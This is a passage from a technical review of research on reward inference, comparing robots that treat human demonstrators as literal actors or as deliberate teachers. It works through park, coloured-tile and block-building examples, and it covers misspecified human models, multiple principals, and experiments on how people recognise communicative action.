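It follows that U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁). The robot is wrong about the person in both pairs, but the pair with the literal robot scores at least as well. Milli and Dragan point out that the argument works for any two neighbouring recursion levels, so a robot that underestimates a teacher by one level scores at least as well as a robot that overestimates a simpler teacher by one level.

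Milli and Dragan's proof allows ties, although they write that the pedagogic robot with a literal person "always" does worse. Their example of choosing between grass and pavement can produce a tie. Suppose the robot only has to guess whether the rules allow walking on the grass. The literal and pedagogic robots will both guess "allowed" if they see the person on the grass and "forbidden" if they see the person on the pavement, so a wrong assumption does no harm. The assumption matters only if the robot's confidence affects the score.

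### Four pairs in the park

One score that depends on confidence is the natural logarithm of the probability the robot assigned to the truth. The score is 0 if the robot was certain of the truth and −0.693 if it gave the truth even odds, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The robot maximizes its expected score by reporting exactly the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives, so the best-response premise holds.

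If the rules allow walking on the grass, the literal walker does so half the time and the soft teacher (α = 1) three-quarters of the time. After seeing the person on the pavement, the literal robot assigns a probability of 1/3 to grass being allowed, and the pedagogic robot assigns 1/5. Milli and Dragan do not score this example, but the scores can be calculated from these numbers.

Take the teacher with the literal robot. If the rules allow grass, the teacher still uses the pavement a quarter of the time, which scores ln(1/3), or −1.099. The other three-quarters score 0, so the average is −0.275. If the rules forbid grass, the teacher always uses the pavement, which scores ln(2/3), or −0.405. The two rules are equally likely, so the overall score is −0.340. The same steps give the other three values:

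| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher** | −0.340 | −0.313 |
| **Literal walker** | −0.477 | −0.514 |

The ranking holds, and the two mistaken pairs are 0.174 apart. Most of that gap doesn't come from the robot's mistake, because the literal robot scores 0.137 more with a teacher than with a literal walker due to the teacher being more informative. The remaining 0.037 comes from misreading the literal walker as a teacher.

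### What each mistake costs

A designer can choose the robot's assumption but usually not the person, so it makes more sense to hold the person fixed and vary that assumption. In the park, mistaking a teacher for a literal walker worsens performance by 0.027 (the difference between −0.313 and −0.340), while mistaking a literal walker for a teacher is somewhat worse, at 0.037. One recursion level further up, where the robot must tell a level-1 teacher from a level-2 teacher, the two mistakes worsen performance by only 0.006 and 0.008.

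The ranking guarantees that neither wrong assumption improves performance, but it doesn't determine which one does more harm. In the cooking simulations by Malik and colleagues, wrongly assuming that the person was literal did more harm. When the people were noisy and the robots expected noise, the four success rates followed the ranking. Mistaking a teacher for a literal person lowered the success rate by 22 percentage points, while the opposite mistake lowered it by 7.

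The ranking also doesn't limit how much harm either wrong assumption can do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied the more general problem of learning from a demonstrator whose behaviour differs from the learner's model. Their learner picks the reward function under which the observed behaviour is most probable. They proved that in tasks with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small difference between the demonstrator and the model can lead the learner to a badly wrong reward function. Their proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions the learner happens to see, which would be unlikely with a real person.

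Hong and colleagues also found a condition that rules out such cases. Roughly, once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action more attractive. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward weights is at most proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the learner's model predicts what the demonstrator does. This divergence is infinite if the demonstrator does something to which the model assigns zero probability.

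This helps explain when each assumption is dangerous. A pedagogic model with a strong preference for informative actions gives almost no probability to walking on the pavement when grass is allowed, although a literal walker does so half the time. The literal model can easily account for a teacher who walks on the grass. In the coloured-tile task, the literal assumption is the dangerous one, because a literal model with very little noise gives almost no probability to a teacher's loops over safe tiles.

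### The worst case and the average

Milli and Dragan's conclusion is easiest to defend as a claim about the worst case. In the ranking, each robot does worse with the literal person than with the teacher, so the literal robot's worst score in the park is −0.477 and the pedagogic robot's is −0.514. In every game that satisfies the premises, the literal robot's worst case is at least as good as the pedagogic robot's.

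The same premises also imply that no robot, including one that hedges between the two assumptions, can improve on the literal robot's worst case over these two types of people. Any robot might meet the literal person, and none does better with that person than R₀. This is a good argument for the literal assumption if the designer has no idea whether people will teach and cares most about avoiding the worst outcome.

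It is not an argument about averages, which depend on how often people teach. Let p be the probability that the person is teaching, and let G and L be the costs of the two mistakes:

G = U(H₁, R₁) − U(H₁, R₀), the cost of mistaking a teacher for a literal person

L = U(H₀, R₀) − U(H₀, R₁), the cost of mistaking a literal person for a teacher

Assuming a teacher gains G with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p. It is better on average when pG > (1 − p)L, which rearranges to:

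p > L / (G + L)

The break-even share of users who teach is 0.0365 / (0.0273 + 0.0365), or about 57%, in the park. In Malik and colleagues' kitchen simulations, it is 7 / (22 + 7), or about 24%. A designer who expected 40% of users to teach should therefore choose the literal robot for the park and the pedagogic robot for the kitchen, although the same theorem covers both.

The break-even point also depends on how strongly the robot expects the teacher to prefer informative actions. It rises from 57% to 65% if both the teacher and the robot's model of the teacher use α = 2 instead of 1, and to 78% if they use α = 4. In Milli and Dragan's illustration, the teacher always walks on the grass when the rules allow it. A pedagogic robot that expects this becomes certain that walking on the grass is forbidden when it sees someone on the pavement. If that person is a literal walker in a park that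 allows walking on the grass, the robot's logarithmic score is minus infinity. The break-even point is then 100%, so any chance of meeting a literal walker favours the literal robot.

A robot that knows p can also combine the two models. At the break-even point in the park, it would lower its belief in "allowed" to 26% after seeing the pavement, between the literal robot's 33% and the pedagogic robot's 20%. Its average score would be −0.391, slightly better than the −0.399 from either fixed assumption. With a literal walker, however, it would score −0.486, so it loses some of the literal robot's protection against the worst case.

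### A robot that the person cannot steer

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) reply to Milli and Dragan that a pedagogic robot gives the person more control over the outcome "regardless of modeling accuracy". In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The target is either shape A, which needs both new blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block earns a point, and each misplaced block loses a point.

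A literal person who wants A puts a block at the side. One who wants B is equally likely to start at the side or on top, because B needs both blocks. If the literal robot initially gives A a probability of b, seeing a block at the side raises this to 2b / (1 + b). When b is below 1/3, the result is still below 1/2, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the person starts on top instead, the robot concludes that they want B. A person who wants A therefore cannot get it with either first move when b is below 1/3.

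The pedagogic robot infers that a person who wanted B would have made that clear by starting on top. It therefore interprets a block at the side as a request for A, so the person can get either shape.

This is a serious fault in the literal robot, but it doesn't change the ranking. Suppose b is 1/4. I again calculated the expected scores from the rules of the example. They are 2 for the teacher with the pedagogic robot, 1.5 for the literal robot with either type of person, and 1.25 for the literal person with the pedagogic robot. The last pair scores lowest because a literal person who wants B starts at the side half the time, and the pedagogic robot then builds towards A.

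Mistaking a teacher for a literal person loses 0.5 here, and the opposite mistake loses 0.25, so the pedagogic robot is better on average if more than a third of people teach. If b is 1/10, the break-even point rises to 78%, since few people want A and the literal robot's blind spot seldom matters. As Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out, the pedagogic robot always lets the person get either shape. But a person who doesn't know how the robot interprets a block at the side cannot use that control, and the robot's accuracy about the person still determines how well they do on average.

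### A teacher who makes things worse

The ranking holds only if teaching does no harm when the robot is literal, and softer models of teaching do not guarantee this. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020) studied the same recursion for speakers and listeners in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*. They proved that the listener's step, which uses Bayes' rule, never lowers the average logarithmic score. The speaker's step can lower it, because a soft speaker trades informativeness against randomness. In their simulations, the score fell as the recursion deepened when α was 0.9 and rose when α was 1.2.

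The park is safe for any α above zero, because the literal walker already chooses as randomly as the rules permit. Any preference for the more informative route can then only help the robot. But a different formula can break the premise even there. Milli and Dragan mention that researchers usually make the teacher's preference exponential in the learner's belief:

P(teacher shows d | r) ∝ exp(learner's belief in r after seeing d)

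Here d is a demonstration and r is the true reward function. Beliefs lie between 0 and 1, so without a multiplier the teacher is indecisive and would walk on forbidden grass 34% of the time. A literal robot that guessed the more likely rule would be right 66% of the time with this teacher and 75% with a literal walker. Multiplying the belief by more than about 1.65 before taking the exponential makes the teacher at least as useful as the walker again.

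A determined teacher can do harm too, by misjudging what the learner knows. Suppose a teacher thinks the newcomer already knows the rule about grass and wants to show where the pavement leads, so the teacher always takes the pavement. The literal robot scores −0.752 and the pedagogic robot −0.916, both lower than the −0.693 they would have scored by ignoring the demonstration. The literal robot with this teacher does worse than the pedagogic robot with a literal walker (−0.514), so the ranking no longer holds. But the case for the literal assumption becomes stronger, because the literal robot gives the misguided lesson less weight.

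People do misjudge learners in this way. In an experiment from *When teaching breaks down* (Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues, 2018), 20 adults knew that a machine switched on whenever blocks B and E were both on top of it. Each chose examples to teach this to ten other people. The teachers rated their confidence at 6.05 out of 7 on average, but only half of the 200 learners could predict the machine's behaviour with at most one mistake. Some learners thought the blocks had to spell a word.

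Aboody and colleagues fed the same examples to a model learner. When it had 30 simple rules to choose from, 15 of the 20 lessons were good enough to identify the right one, but with 120 rules only 5 were. With 120 rules, only 2 lessons led a literal version of the model to give the right rule a probability of 95%, so assuming a helpful teacher still had some value. Nobody in the study learned from a person who was merely using the machine, so the results show that teachers overlook hypotheses but not that their lessons were worse than no teaching.

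The harm a teacher's mistake does depends on what the teacher misjudges. Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, analysed a teacher who plans a whole lesson in advance. If the teacher's estimates of the learner's starting beliefs are each within 10% of the truth, the learner's final error is at most about 22% above the teacher's target. There is no such limit when the teacher misjudges how fast the learner learns, and in some tasks this mistake leaves the learner wrong at least half the time. Devidze and colleagues found that the main problem was stopping the lesson at the wrong point, which a teacher could avoid by checking the learner's progress.

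Errors about the other player may also matter more when the reasoning has few steps. Small differences between the two players' assumptions barely change the fully recursive solution, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* that models which stop after one or two steps are much more sensitive to them. The pedagogic person and robot in Milli and Dragan's ranking are one step from literal.

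### A learner that cannot make the best response

A robot can have accurate beliefs and still use them badly, for example by guessing at random in proportion to them. If its belief in "forbidden" is 2/3, it guesses "forbidden" two times out of three. With a literal walker, among robots that guess this way, the literal robot is right 67% of the time and the pedagogic robot 70%. The wrong assumption helps here because it makes the robot overconfident, which partly offsets the excess randomness in its guesses. A robot that always picked the more likely rule would be right 75% of the time under either assumption.

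More often, the best response is too hard to compute. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that exact solutions to assistance games are generally intractable, and their own fast method works only where the person can signal every goal without losing any reward. In other cases, a pedagogic robot has to approximate, and it then isn't guaranteed to do better than a literal robot, even with a perfect teacher. The guarantee also doesn't hold if the robot responds perfectly to a model of teaching that real teachers don't follow, as happened when Milli and Dragan used human demonstrations.

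### When people want different things

The proof also requires the person and the robot to share a payoff, which fails as soon as one robot serves several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) analyses this situation. For example, a thermostat might learn from two flatmates by averaging the temperatures they choose. If one wants 20 degrees and sets it to 20, the other, who wants 24, can get exactly that by setting it to 28.

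Like a teacher, the second flatmate chooses her action for its effect on the learner, but she is trying to mislead it. A literal thermostat infers that she really prefers 28 degrees, and one that assumes honest teaching is no better at detecting the exaggeration. Her strategy raises her own payoff and lowers the other flatmate's, so it won't necessarily raise the total that the thermostat is supposed to maximise.

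Cleverer averaging does not solve the problem. Fickinger and colleagues apply a 1978 theorem by Allan Gibbard. It implies that a learning method can remove every incentive to misrepresent preferences only if it limits the outcome to two options, lets one person decide, or picks at random among such methods. They also show that when the learner uses a common type of IRL, a computer can quickly work out how best to exaggerate one's preferences.

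The proposed remedy is to learn from demonstrations that have real consequences for the demonstrator. If the flatmate had to live at 28 degrees for a month before the thermostat took over, exaggerating would be much less attractive. In a voting example with three people and three options, a third of the possible preferences allow manipulation when the vote affects only the group's decision. The share falls to a ninth when each person's own choice also has direct consequences that matter to them as much as the group's decision.

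## Which wrong assumption costs more with real demonstrations?

The ranking of the four pairs assumes that each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects. A real robot cannot guarantee this, because nobody has an exact model of real people. Milli and Dragan therefore also tested the ranking on the paths that people took in the coloured-tile task. The literal robot did better than the pedagogic one with people who were just doing the task. It also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, which the theorem did not predict.

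### Four pairings on the coloured tiles

The robot first treated the eight possible reward functions as equally likely. It updated these probabilities after every step of a path and then named the most probable function. Its score was the share of paths for which this guess was right. Random guessing would score one in eight.

The literal robot expected a Boltzmann walker. The pedagogic robot expected the teaching demonstrator from the 2018 model of Ho and colleagues. From best to worst, the pairings came out in this order:

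1. Literal robot with people who were teaching
2. Pedagogic robot with people who were teaching
3. Literal robot with literal people
4. Pedagogic robot with literal people

The robot is wrong about the person only in the first and last pairings, and the difference between those two was significant, as the theorem predicts. The first two pairings came out in the opposite order to the theorem's, but the difference between them was not significant. When Milli and Dragan replaced the human paths with paths generated from the models, the pedagogic robot did better with teachers, as expected. Real teachers must therefore differ from the model of a teacher in some way that affects how well the robot does.

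Milli and Dragan conclude that the robot should be literal whether or not people are teaching. For people who teach, the data show only that the pedagogic robot's predicted advantage did not appear. The significant result also doesn't isolate the effect of the robot's assumption, because the two pairings it compares differ in both the person and the robot, and either robot learns more from the paths of people who were teaching.

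A made-up case shows how the pedagogic robot could go wrong. Suppose both robots start out 50% sure that purple tiles are safe, and then see someone cross one on the way to the goal. A literal walker does this 40% of the time if purple is safe and 10% of the time if it is dangerous, so the literal robot becomes 80% sure that purple is safe. A teacher would usually linger on a safe tile, and makes a single quick crossing only 5% of the time if purple is safe and 10% if it is dangerous. The pedagogic robot's belief that purple is safe therefore falls to 33%, and it guesses "dangerous". If purple is in fact safe, the pedagogic robot makes this mistake whether the person is a literal walker or a teacher who lingers less than the model predicts.

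### Teachers who sometimes just act

Milli and Dragan's explanation starts from the theorem, which places both of the literal robot's scores between the pedagogic robot's two scores. The literal robot's score therefore drops less when a supposed teacher turns out to be literal. If some people in the teaching group were not really teaching, this would lower the pedagogic robot's score more.

To test this, they checked which model fitted each participant better. The literal model fitted better for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task (26 of 29), but the pedagogic model fitted better for only 70.0% of those who were supposed to be teaching. No whole number out of 29 gives 70.0%, but 21 out of 30 does, so the analysis may have included someone whom Ho and colleagues left out. With so few people, the true share in the teaching group could be anywhere from about half to 85%.

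Ho and colleagues' 2020 analysis of the same paths also suggests that the teachers varied. In the Show group, the statistic comparing the two models had a mean of 13.50 and a standard deviation of 8.78. Rejecting the literal model for a single participant at the 5% level requires a value of about 7.8, which some of the teachers probably did not reach.

Milli and Dragan then simulated a group in which 70% of the demonstrations followed the pedagogic model and the rest were literal. The pedagogic robot's accuracy fell from 100% to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This implies that the pedagogic robot was right about two-thirds of the time on the literal demonstrations, because 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 67% is about 90%.

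They also tried a model in which each person switches between teaching and plain doing from one step to the next:

P(step) = α × P(step | teacher) + (1 − α) × P(step | literal demonstrator)

If everyone has the same α, the value that best fits the teaching group is 0.5. The pedagogic robot was 97% accurate with simulated people who had that value. When Milli and Dragan estimated α separately for each person, many of the values lay towards one end of the range or the other, and the robot's accuracy with simulated people who had those values fell to 90%. A path that is half teaching probably still contains enough deliberate signals for the robot to interpret it correctly, whereas someone who never teaches gives none.

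The good fit of this mixture doesn't prove that people switch between two modes. Even with α = 0.01 or α = 0.99, the mixture fitted far better than either model alone. Suppose the literal model gives a certain step a probability of one in a million and the pedagogic model gives it 30%. With α = 0.01, the mixture gives the step a probability of about 0.3%, 3,000 times the literal model's figure, while reducing the probability of any other step by at most 1% of its value. The improvement therefore shows that people sometimes take steps that one model treats as nearly impossible, whatever their reason.

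Milli and Dragan say that the mixture doesn't fully explain the result. At 90%, the pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal robot in the simulations but slightly less accurate with real teachers. They conclude that people also depart from the model in unknown ways, and they think the best reason to choose the literal robot is that it is robust to these departures.

This argument generalises from the departures of one group of people on one board. Other departures could hurt the literal robot more, as happened in Malik and colleagues' simulated kitchens when a literal robot that expected noise was paired with people who were teaching. The literal robot's lead with real teachers may also be due to chance. If so, the only thing left to explain would be why the pedagogic robot did worse with real teachers than in simulation.

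### When better predictions make worse inferences

The mixture predicted the teachers' steps much better than the pedagogic model did, but when Milli and Dragan gave it to the robot, the robot's guesses were no more accurate. They explain that predicting behaviour from a known reward function is a different task from inferring an unknown reward function from behaviour, and that a model can improve at the first while getting worse at the second.

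They prove this with an abstract example of nine observations, which can be restated in terms of a purple tile. Suppose a robot has data on three people for whom purple was safe and six for whom it was dangerous, and is choosing between two models of how people behave:

| | Crosses purple | Stays far from purple | Walks around purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Observed when purple was safe** | 2 people | 1 person | 0 people |
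| **Observed when purple was dangerous** | 0 people | 2 people | 4 people |
| **Both models, if purple is safe** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Model A, if purple is dangerous** | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **Model B, if purple is dangerous** | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the observed frequencies exactly. It makes the nine observations four times as probable as Model B does, so it is the better predictor.

Now suppose the robot doesn't know whether purple is safe and begins with even odds. Under both models, crossing purple proves that it is safe and walking around it proves that it is dangerous. The models disagree only about the three people who stayed far away. Model A leaves the robot undecided about each of them, so the probability it assigns to the truth in all three cases is (1/2)³, or 0.125. Model B puts the chance that purple is dangerous at 2/3. This is right for two of the three people, so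 the corresponding probability is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.148. The worse predictor leads to better inferences. (Milli and Dragan's printed expression contains an extra factor of 2/3, which would reverse the result, but their conclusion is correct.)

The example works because the robot's starting odds are wrong. Purple was dangerous in six of the nine cases, but the robot assumed that danger and safety were equally likely, and Model B's error happened to compensate. If the robot starts with a 2/3 chance of danger, Model A gives 0.148 and Model B only 0.128. Wrong starting odds cannot explain what went wrong in the coloured-tile task, where each participant demonstrated all eight reward functions once, so equal starting odds were correct.

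A model that predicts behaviour better can still be worse for inferring the reward, even when the starting odds are right, if it is good at predicting things that do not depend on the reward. Suppose 90% of people begin by going up, whatever the colours mean. Later, 60% cross purple if it is safe and 40% if it is dangerous. One model predicts the first step accurately but treats crossing as a coin toss, and the other does the reverse. The first gives people's behaviour a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 36%, compared with 26% for the second. But a robot that uses the first model learns nothing about purple, while one that uses the second can guess correctly whether purple is safe 60% of the time. Many steps in the coloured-tile task lead towards the goal, so the mixture may have improved its predictions mostly on steps that reveal little about the colours.

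Steinhardt and Evans gave a similar warning in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the real goal could predict every day, but a few small errors about how the person pursues it would make its predictions less accurate than the first model's. If a designer chooses the model with the better predictions, the robot will learn to provide more boring tasks.

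Milli and Dragan suggest fitting a model directly to how well it recovers the reward function. This is harder because each adjustment requires calculating the probability of the behaviour under every possible reward function, not just the true one. That is manageable with eight functions, but not with very many.

A learner can avoid this calculation by training a network to predict the goal from a demonstration, without modelling how the demonstrator chooses actions. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues tried this in their block-moving task. With 100 demonstrations per goal from the pedagogic teacher, the network identified the right goal 46% of the time, while the learner that compared each demonstration with its own behaviour did so 69% of the time. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the network reached 82% and the other learner 85%. Training a network to infer goals directly can therefore work,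 but here it needed far more data, and someone had to label each demonstration with its goal.

### One dataset and one way of scoring

Milli and Dragan's test used the paths of about 60 people on one board. Each person contributed eight paths, which all reflect that person's habits, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of paths from different people would. The test also had only eight possible reward functions, so it cannot show what happens when a teacher has to convey something more complicated.

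Another limitation is that Milli and Dragan took their model settings from the 2018 paper by Ho and colleagues, who had not chosen them to make a robot's inferences accurate. In that paper, a literal person's noise is 0.08, much less than the 3.0 a literal observer expects. Milli and Dragan use a single symbol for both, so their literal robot could have expected either value.

Stepping on a dangerous tile loses 2 points, so seeing someone step on a colour once can multiply a literal robot's odds that the colour is safe by up to about 2 if the noise setting is 3.0, but by up to 72 billion if it is 0.08. The model of a teacher has a noise setting of 1.0, which gives a factor of about 7 before counting any reward for teaching. The two robots therefore differed in how much each step changed their estimates, as well as in whether they assumed a teacher. A literal robot that assumes a lot of noise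 might have done better because it was more cautious. To separate the two explanations, researchers could fit each robot's noise setting to one group of people and test the robots on another.

The score could also affect the ranking, because it counts only the robot's top guess. Suppose the literal robot gives the true reward function a probability of 60% on each of two paths, while the pedagogic robot gives it 99% on one and 40% on the other, where it prefers a wrong function. The literal robot scores 100% on top guesses and the pedagogic robot 50%, but the pedagogic robot gives the truth a higher average probability, about 70% compared with 60%. Milli and Dragan's score also gives no credit for getting two of the three colours right, and counts avoiding a safe colour as just as bad as walking onto a dangerous one.

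In 2020, Ho and colleagues gave the same human paths to their own simulated observers and measured the probability each observer assigned to the correct answer for each colour. They report that the general pattern matched the judgements of human observers, who gained a little from a pedagogic interpretation. So even with the same paths, the disadvantage Milli and Dragan found may depend on the settings or the scoring.

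The human observers are the best evidence that a pedagogic interpretation doesn't have to be harmful. Those who wrongly believed that a literal person was teaching made the same mistake as the pedagogic robot in the worst of Milli and Dragan's four pairings, yet their estimated odds of a correct answer rose slightly. The reported standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.3 for the factor by which the odds changed, so a small loss is still possible. For someone who would otherwise be right 75% of the time, a factor of 0.9 would lower accuracy to about 73%.

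People may have avoided a larger loss because they applied the assumption less strictly than the robot did. Even after reading that their partner was teaching, they could doubt it when the path looked like an ordinary walk to the goal, whereas the robot could not revise its assumption about whether it was watching a teacher.

### Later tests of wrong human models

Later work has mostly studied other mistakes about people, such as assuming that someone plans further ahead than they do. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared simulated robots that had the correct model of a person's bias with robots that always assumed Boltzmann behaviour. Using the wrong model harmed reward inference much more than the differences between the biases did. In one example, a short-sighted person chooses a small nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to consider a larger, more distant one. A robot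 that assumes the person considered both concludes that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar mistake about a procrastinator. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a robot that expects noisy but otherwise rational behaviour is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. When she finally does it, the robot attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns to roughly its original estimate of how much she cares. A robot that allows for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the present never becomes so confident. It avoids the worst error even though it doesn't know in advance that she procrastinates.

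Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging. In their gridworlds, a person can stop at a nearby reward or risk a longer route past lava to a better one, and moves go astray 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others cared too little about later rewards. In both cases, when the robot's model predicted behaviour nearly correctly, the robot also estimated the reward nearly correctly.

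Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game of steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot had to infer the pad's location from their flying. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a robot that expects skilled flying could easily mistake the crash site for the target. The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten players and used it as the demonstrator. They then gradually changed the robot's model of the demonstrator from a near-perfect pilot to that program, and the error in the inferred location fell as the model became more accurate.

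This result differs from Milli and Dragan's finding that a better predictor did not help, but the two experiments improved the model in different ways. In Lunar Lander, the robot's model moved closer to the exact program that produced the behaviour. Milli and Dragan mixed two models that were both wrong about people, so the mixture could fit better without being close to the truth. Hong and colleagues also claim more than their theorem shows when they write that refining the model will steadily improve the inferred reward. The theorem sets an upper limit on the expected error, and a refinement can lower that limit without lowering the error.

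*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* examines the same problem for the three most common models of behaviour, which are perfect optimality, Boltzmann behaviour and a related maximum-entropy model. According to the paper, all three are much simpler than real human behaviour and may cause systematic errors with real data. A literal robot usually relies on one of them, so the literal assumption does not avoid having a wrong model.

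None of these studies compared people who were teaching with people who were not. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues made that comparison, but with simulated teachers. With 100 demonstrations per goal, the self-checking learner with an ordinary teacher did better than the ordinary learner with a pedagogic teacher, which looks like the reverse of Milli and Dragan's ranking. With 500 demonstrations per goal, the ordinary learner with a pedagogic teacher led by 79% to 76%. Neither result tests the ranking, because the self-checking learner never assumes that it has a teacher.

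## Can an observer tell whether someone is teaching or simply acting?

Milli and Dragan's robots kept the same assumption about a person whatever that person did. An observer can instead treat teaching as one more unknown, and infer it from the behaviour along with the goal. Let r be a reward function (or a rule), let m be either "teaching" or "literal", and let d be the observed behaviour. Bayes' rule then gives:

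P(r, m | d) ∝ P(d | r, m) × P(r) × P(m)

To tell whether someone is teaching or simply acting, an observer needs a model of how teachers behave, a model of how literal demonstrators behave, and a starting estimate of how common teaching is.

### Two answers from one crossing

Take the park again, this time with a strict teacher, who always walks on the grass if the rules allow it. If the person is as likely to be teaching as not, there are four equally likely cases:

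| | Chance of walking on the grass | Chance of taking the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Grass allowed, literal walker | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Grass allowed, strict teacher | 1 | 0 |
| Grass forbidden, literal walker | 0 | 1 |
| Grass forbidden, strict teacher | 0 | 1 |

If the person walks on the grass, only the first two cases remain, and the probability of teaching rises from 1/2 to 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3. If the person takes the pavement, the remaining cases have weights of 1/2, 1 and 1. The probability of teaching falls to 1 / 2.5 = 2/5, and the probability that the rules allow grass falls to 0.5 / 2.5 = 1/5. A literal learner would put the probability that grass is allowed at 1/3, and a learner certain of having a strict teacher would put it at 0. The average of these two estimates is 1/5 when they are weighted by the updated probabilities that the person is simply acting (3/5) or teaching (2/5).

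Because of this doubt, the observer avoids the infinitely bad logarithmic score that a robot can get when it is certain of a strict teacher but is watching a literal walker. With its joint inference, the observer averages −0.514 with literal walkers, slightly worse than the literal robot's −0.477, and −0.112 with strict teachers, better than the literal robot's −0.203.

An observer learns least about whether someone is teaching when knowing would help most. If the person walks on the grass, the observer knows grass is allowed whether or not the person was teaching. If the person takes the pavement, the rule is still in doubt, but the choice is weaker evidence about teaching because a teacher and a literal walker would both take the pavement if grass were forbidden. Seeing someone cross the grass can still help later, when the same person takes the pavement in a second park with its own rules.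 An observer who by then thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the person is teaching puts the chance that grass is allowed there at 1/7, instead of the 1/5 it would be without the earlier crossing.

An observer also cannot tell from one crossing what kind of teachers there are. In a group made up equally of strict teachers and literal walkers, people use permitted grass three-quarters of the time on average, as often as a soft teacher with α = 1. The observer can distinguish this mixed group from soft teachers only by watching the same person more than once. Over two crossings, a soft teacher would use both routes 3/8 of the time, while someone from the mixed group would do so only 1/4 of the time, because strict teachers never use both.

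### An observer that starts out unsure

Ho and colleagues built such an observer, the "uncertain pragmatic observer", for their 2020 paper. It estimates which colours are safe, or how strong the jumpers are, together with the probability that the demonstrator means to be informative. Given the human demonstrations, it estimated that probability to be 0.09 higher for Show participants than for Do participants in the coloured-tile task, and 0.17 higher in the jumper task (both p < .001).

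These are differences between averages, whereas an observer has to judge individuals. The reported t values, 3.51 and 7.20, imply that the Show and Do averages were about 0.9 standard deviations apart with the coloured tiles and 1.6 with the jumpers. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the averages would classify about 68% of people correctly in the first task and 79% in the second, compared with 50% by guessing. The observer would also have to watch all eight or 16 of a person's rounds to reach this accuracy.

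Some of the overlap may exist because teaching is a matter of degree. When Ho and colleagues fitted their model to each person, the average weight on the observer's beliefs was 5.31 in the Show condition and 2.55 in the Do condition of the coloured-tile task, and 5.68 and 1.49 in the jumper task. The fitted weight could not go below zero, so chance alone would raise the Do averages. But if some of that weight is real, a choice between "teaching" and "not teaching" is too simple for the observer.

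The people who watched these demonstrations judged colours and jumpers but were not asked whether their partner was teaching. Most evidence about how people recognise such intentions comes from research on gestures.

### Walking in circles for a helicopter

In *Movement as a message*, Royka, Aboody and Jara-Ettinger (2018) told 30 people about an anthropologist living on a remote island under thick tree cover. Some days he walks in a prearranged pattern to send a message to a helicopter, and other days he just goes about his work. Participants watched 23 short videos of his movements, shown as a moving dot, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely he was to be communicating.

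The researchers measured each path's efficiency by dividing the straight-line distance between its ends by the distance walked. Less efficient paths received higher ratings (r = −0.80). Winding paths are also visually more complicated, so a second experiment showed another 30 people identical paths with and without lakes along both sides. The lakes made a winding route the sensible way to walk, and the average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99. A third experiment kept the total distance constant and varied how often the dot retraced its path. More retracing led to higher ratings.

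The proposed explanation is that people look for an external goal, such as reaching a place or moving an object, and suspect a message when the movement rules one out. Someone who walks back and forth without changing anything must be doing it for the sake of the movement itself. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, concluded that people expect communicative actions to reveal efficiently, meaning quickly, that they lack an external goal. Repeating a movement does this well, although it is a very inefficient way to reach a place.

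People who need to send a signal seem to follow the same principle. In *I Know You Know I'm Signaling*, Royka, Schouwstra and colleagues (2021) had 78 people steer a robot arm over buttons in the top half of a screen. When an alarm sounded, they had to warn a supposed partner who could see only the arm and knew roughly where the buttons were. Of the signals, 69% stayed in the bottom half, where there was nothing to press, and most of those were repeated movements such as small circles.

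Their model explains why. It has four possible movements, one of which goes straight to the buttons. Someone pressing buttons always makes that movement, while a naive signaller picks any of the four at random. If an observer starts with even odds between the two and sees the arm go straight to the buttons, the chance that it is a signal is only (1/4) / (1 + 1/4) = 1/5. The other three movements have no practical use, so the observer takes them for signals, and a signaller who anticipates this prefers them. If there are buttons in every direction, then under the model a signaller should go out and back, since someone pressing buttons has no reason to retrace a path.

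The loops in the coloured-tile task fit this account because returning to a tile only informs the observer. Many demonstrations fit it less well because they also have a practical result. A parent who shows a child how to tie a shoe also gets the shoe tied, and someone who crosses the park to show that walking on the grass is allowed also reaches the other side.

### Drinking from a mug that is out of reach of the hand

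Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating through Acting*, tested whether a visible practical purpose makes an action look less communicative. They filmed an actress performing 30 actions, such as drinking from a mug, and kept her movement the same while changing where the object was. The frame cut off her eyes, so viewers could not rely on eye contact. Thirty students watched one-second clips, rated how communicative each was from 1 to 7, and described what she was doing:

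| Where the object was | Average rating | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| In her hand | 4.23 | 98% |
| On the table within reach, but untouched | 5.29 | 85% |
| Absent | 3.87 | 42% |

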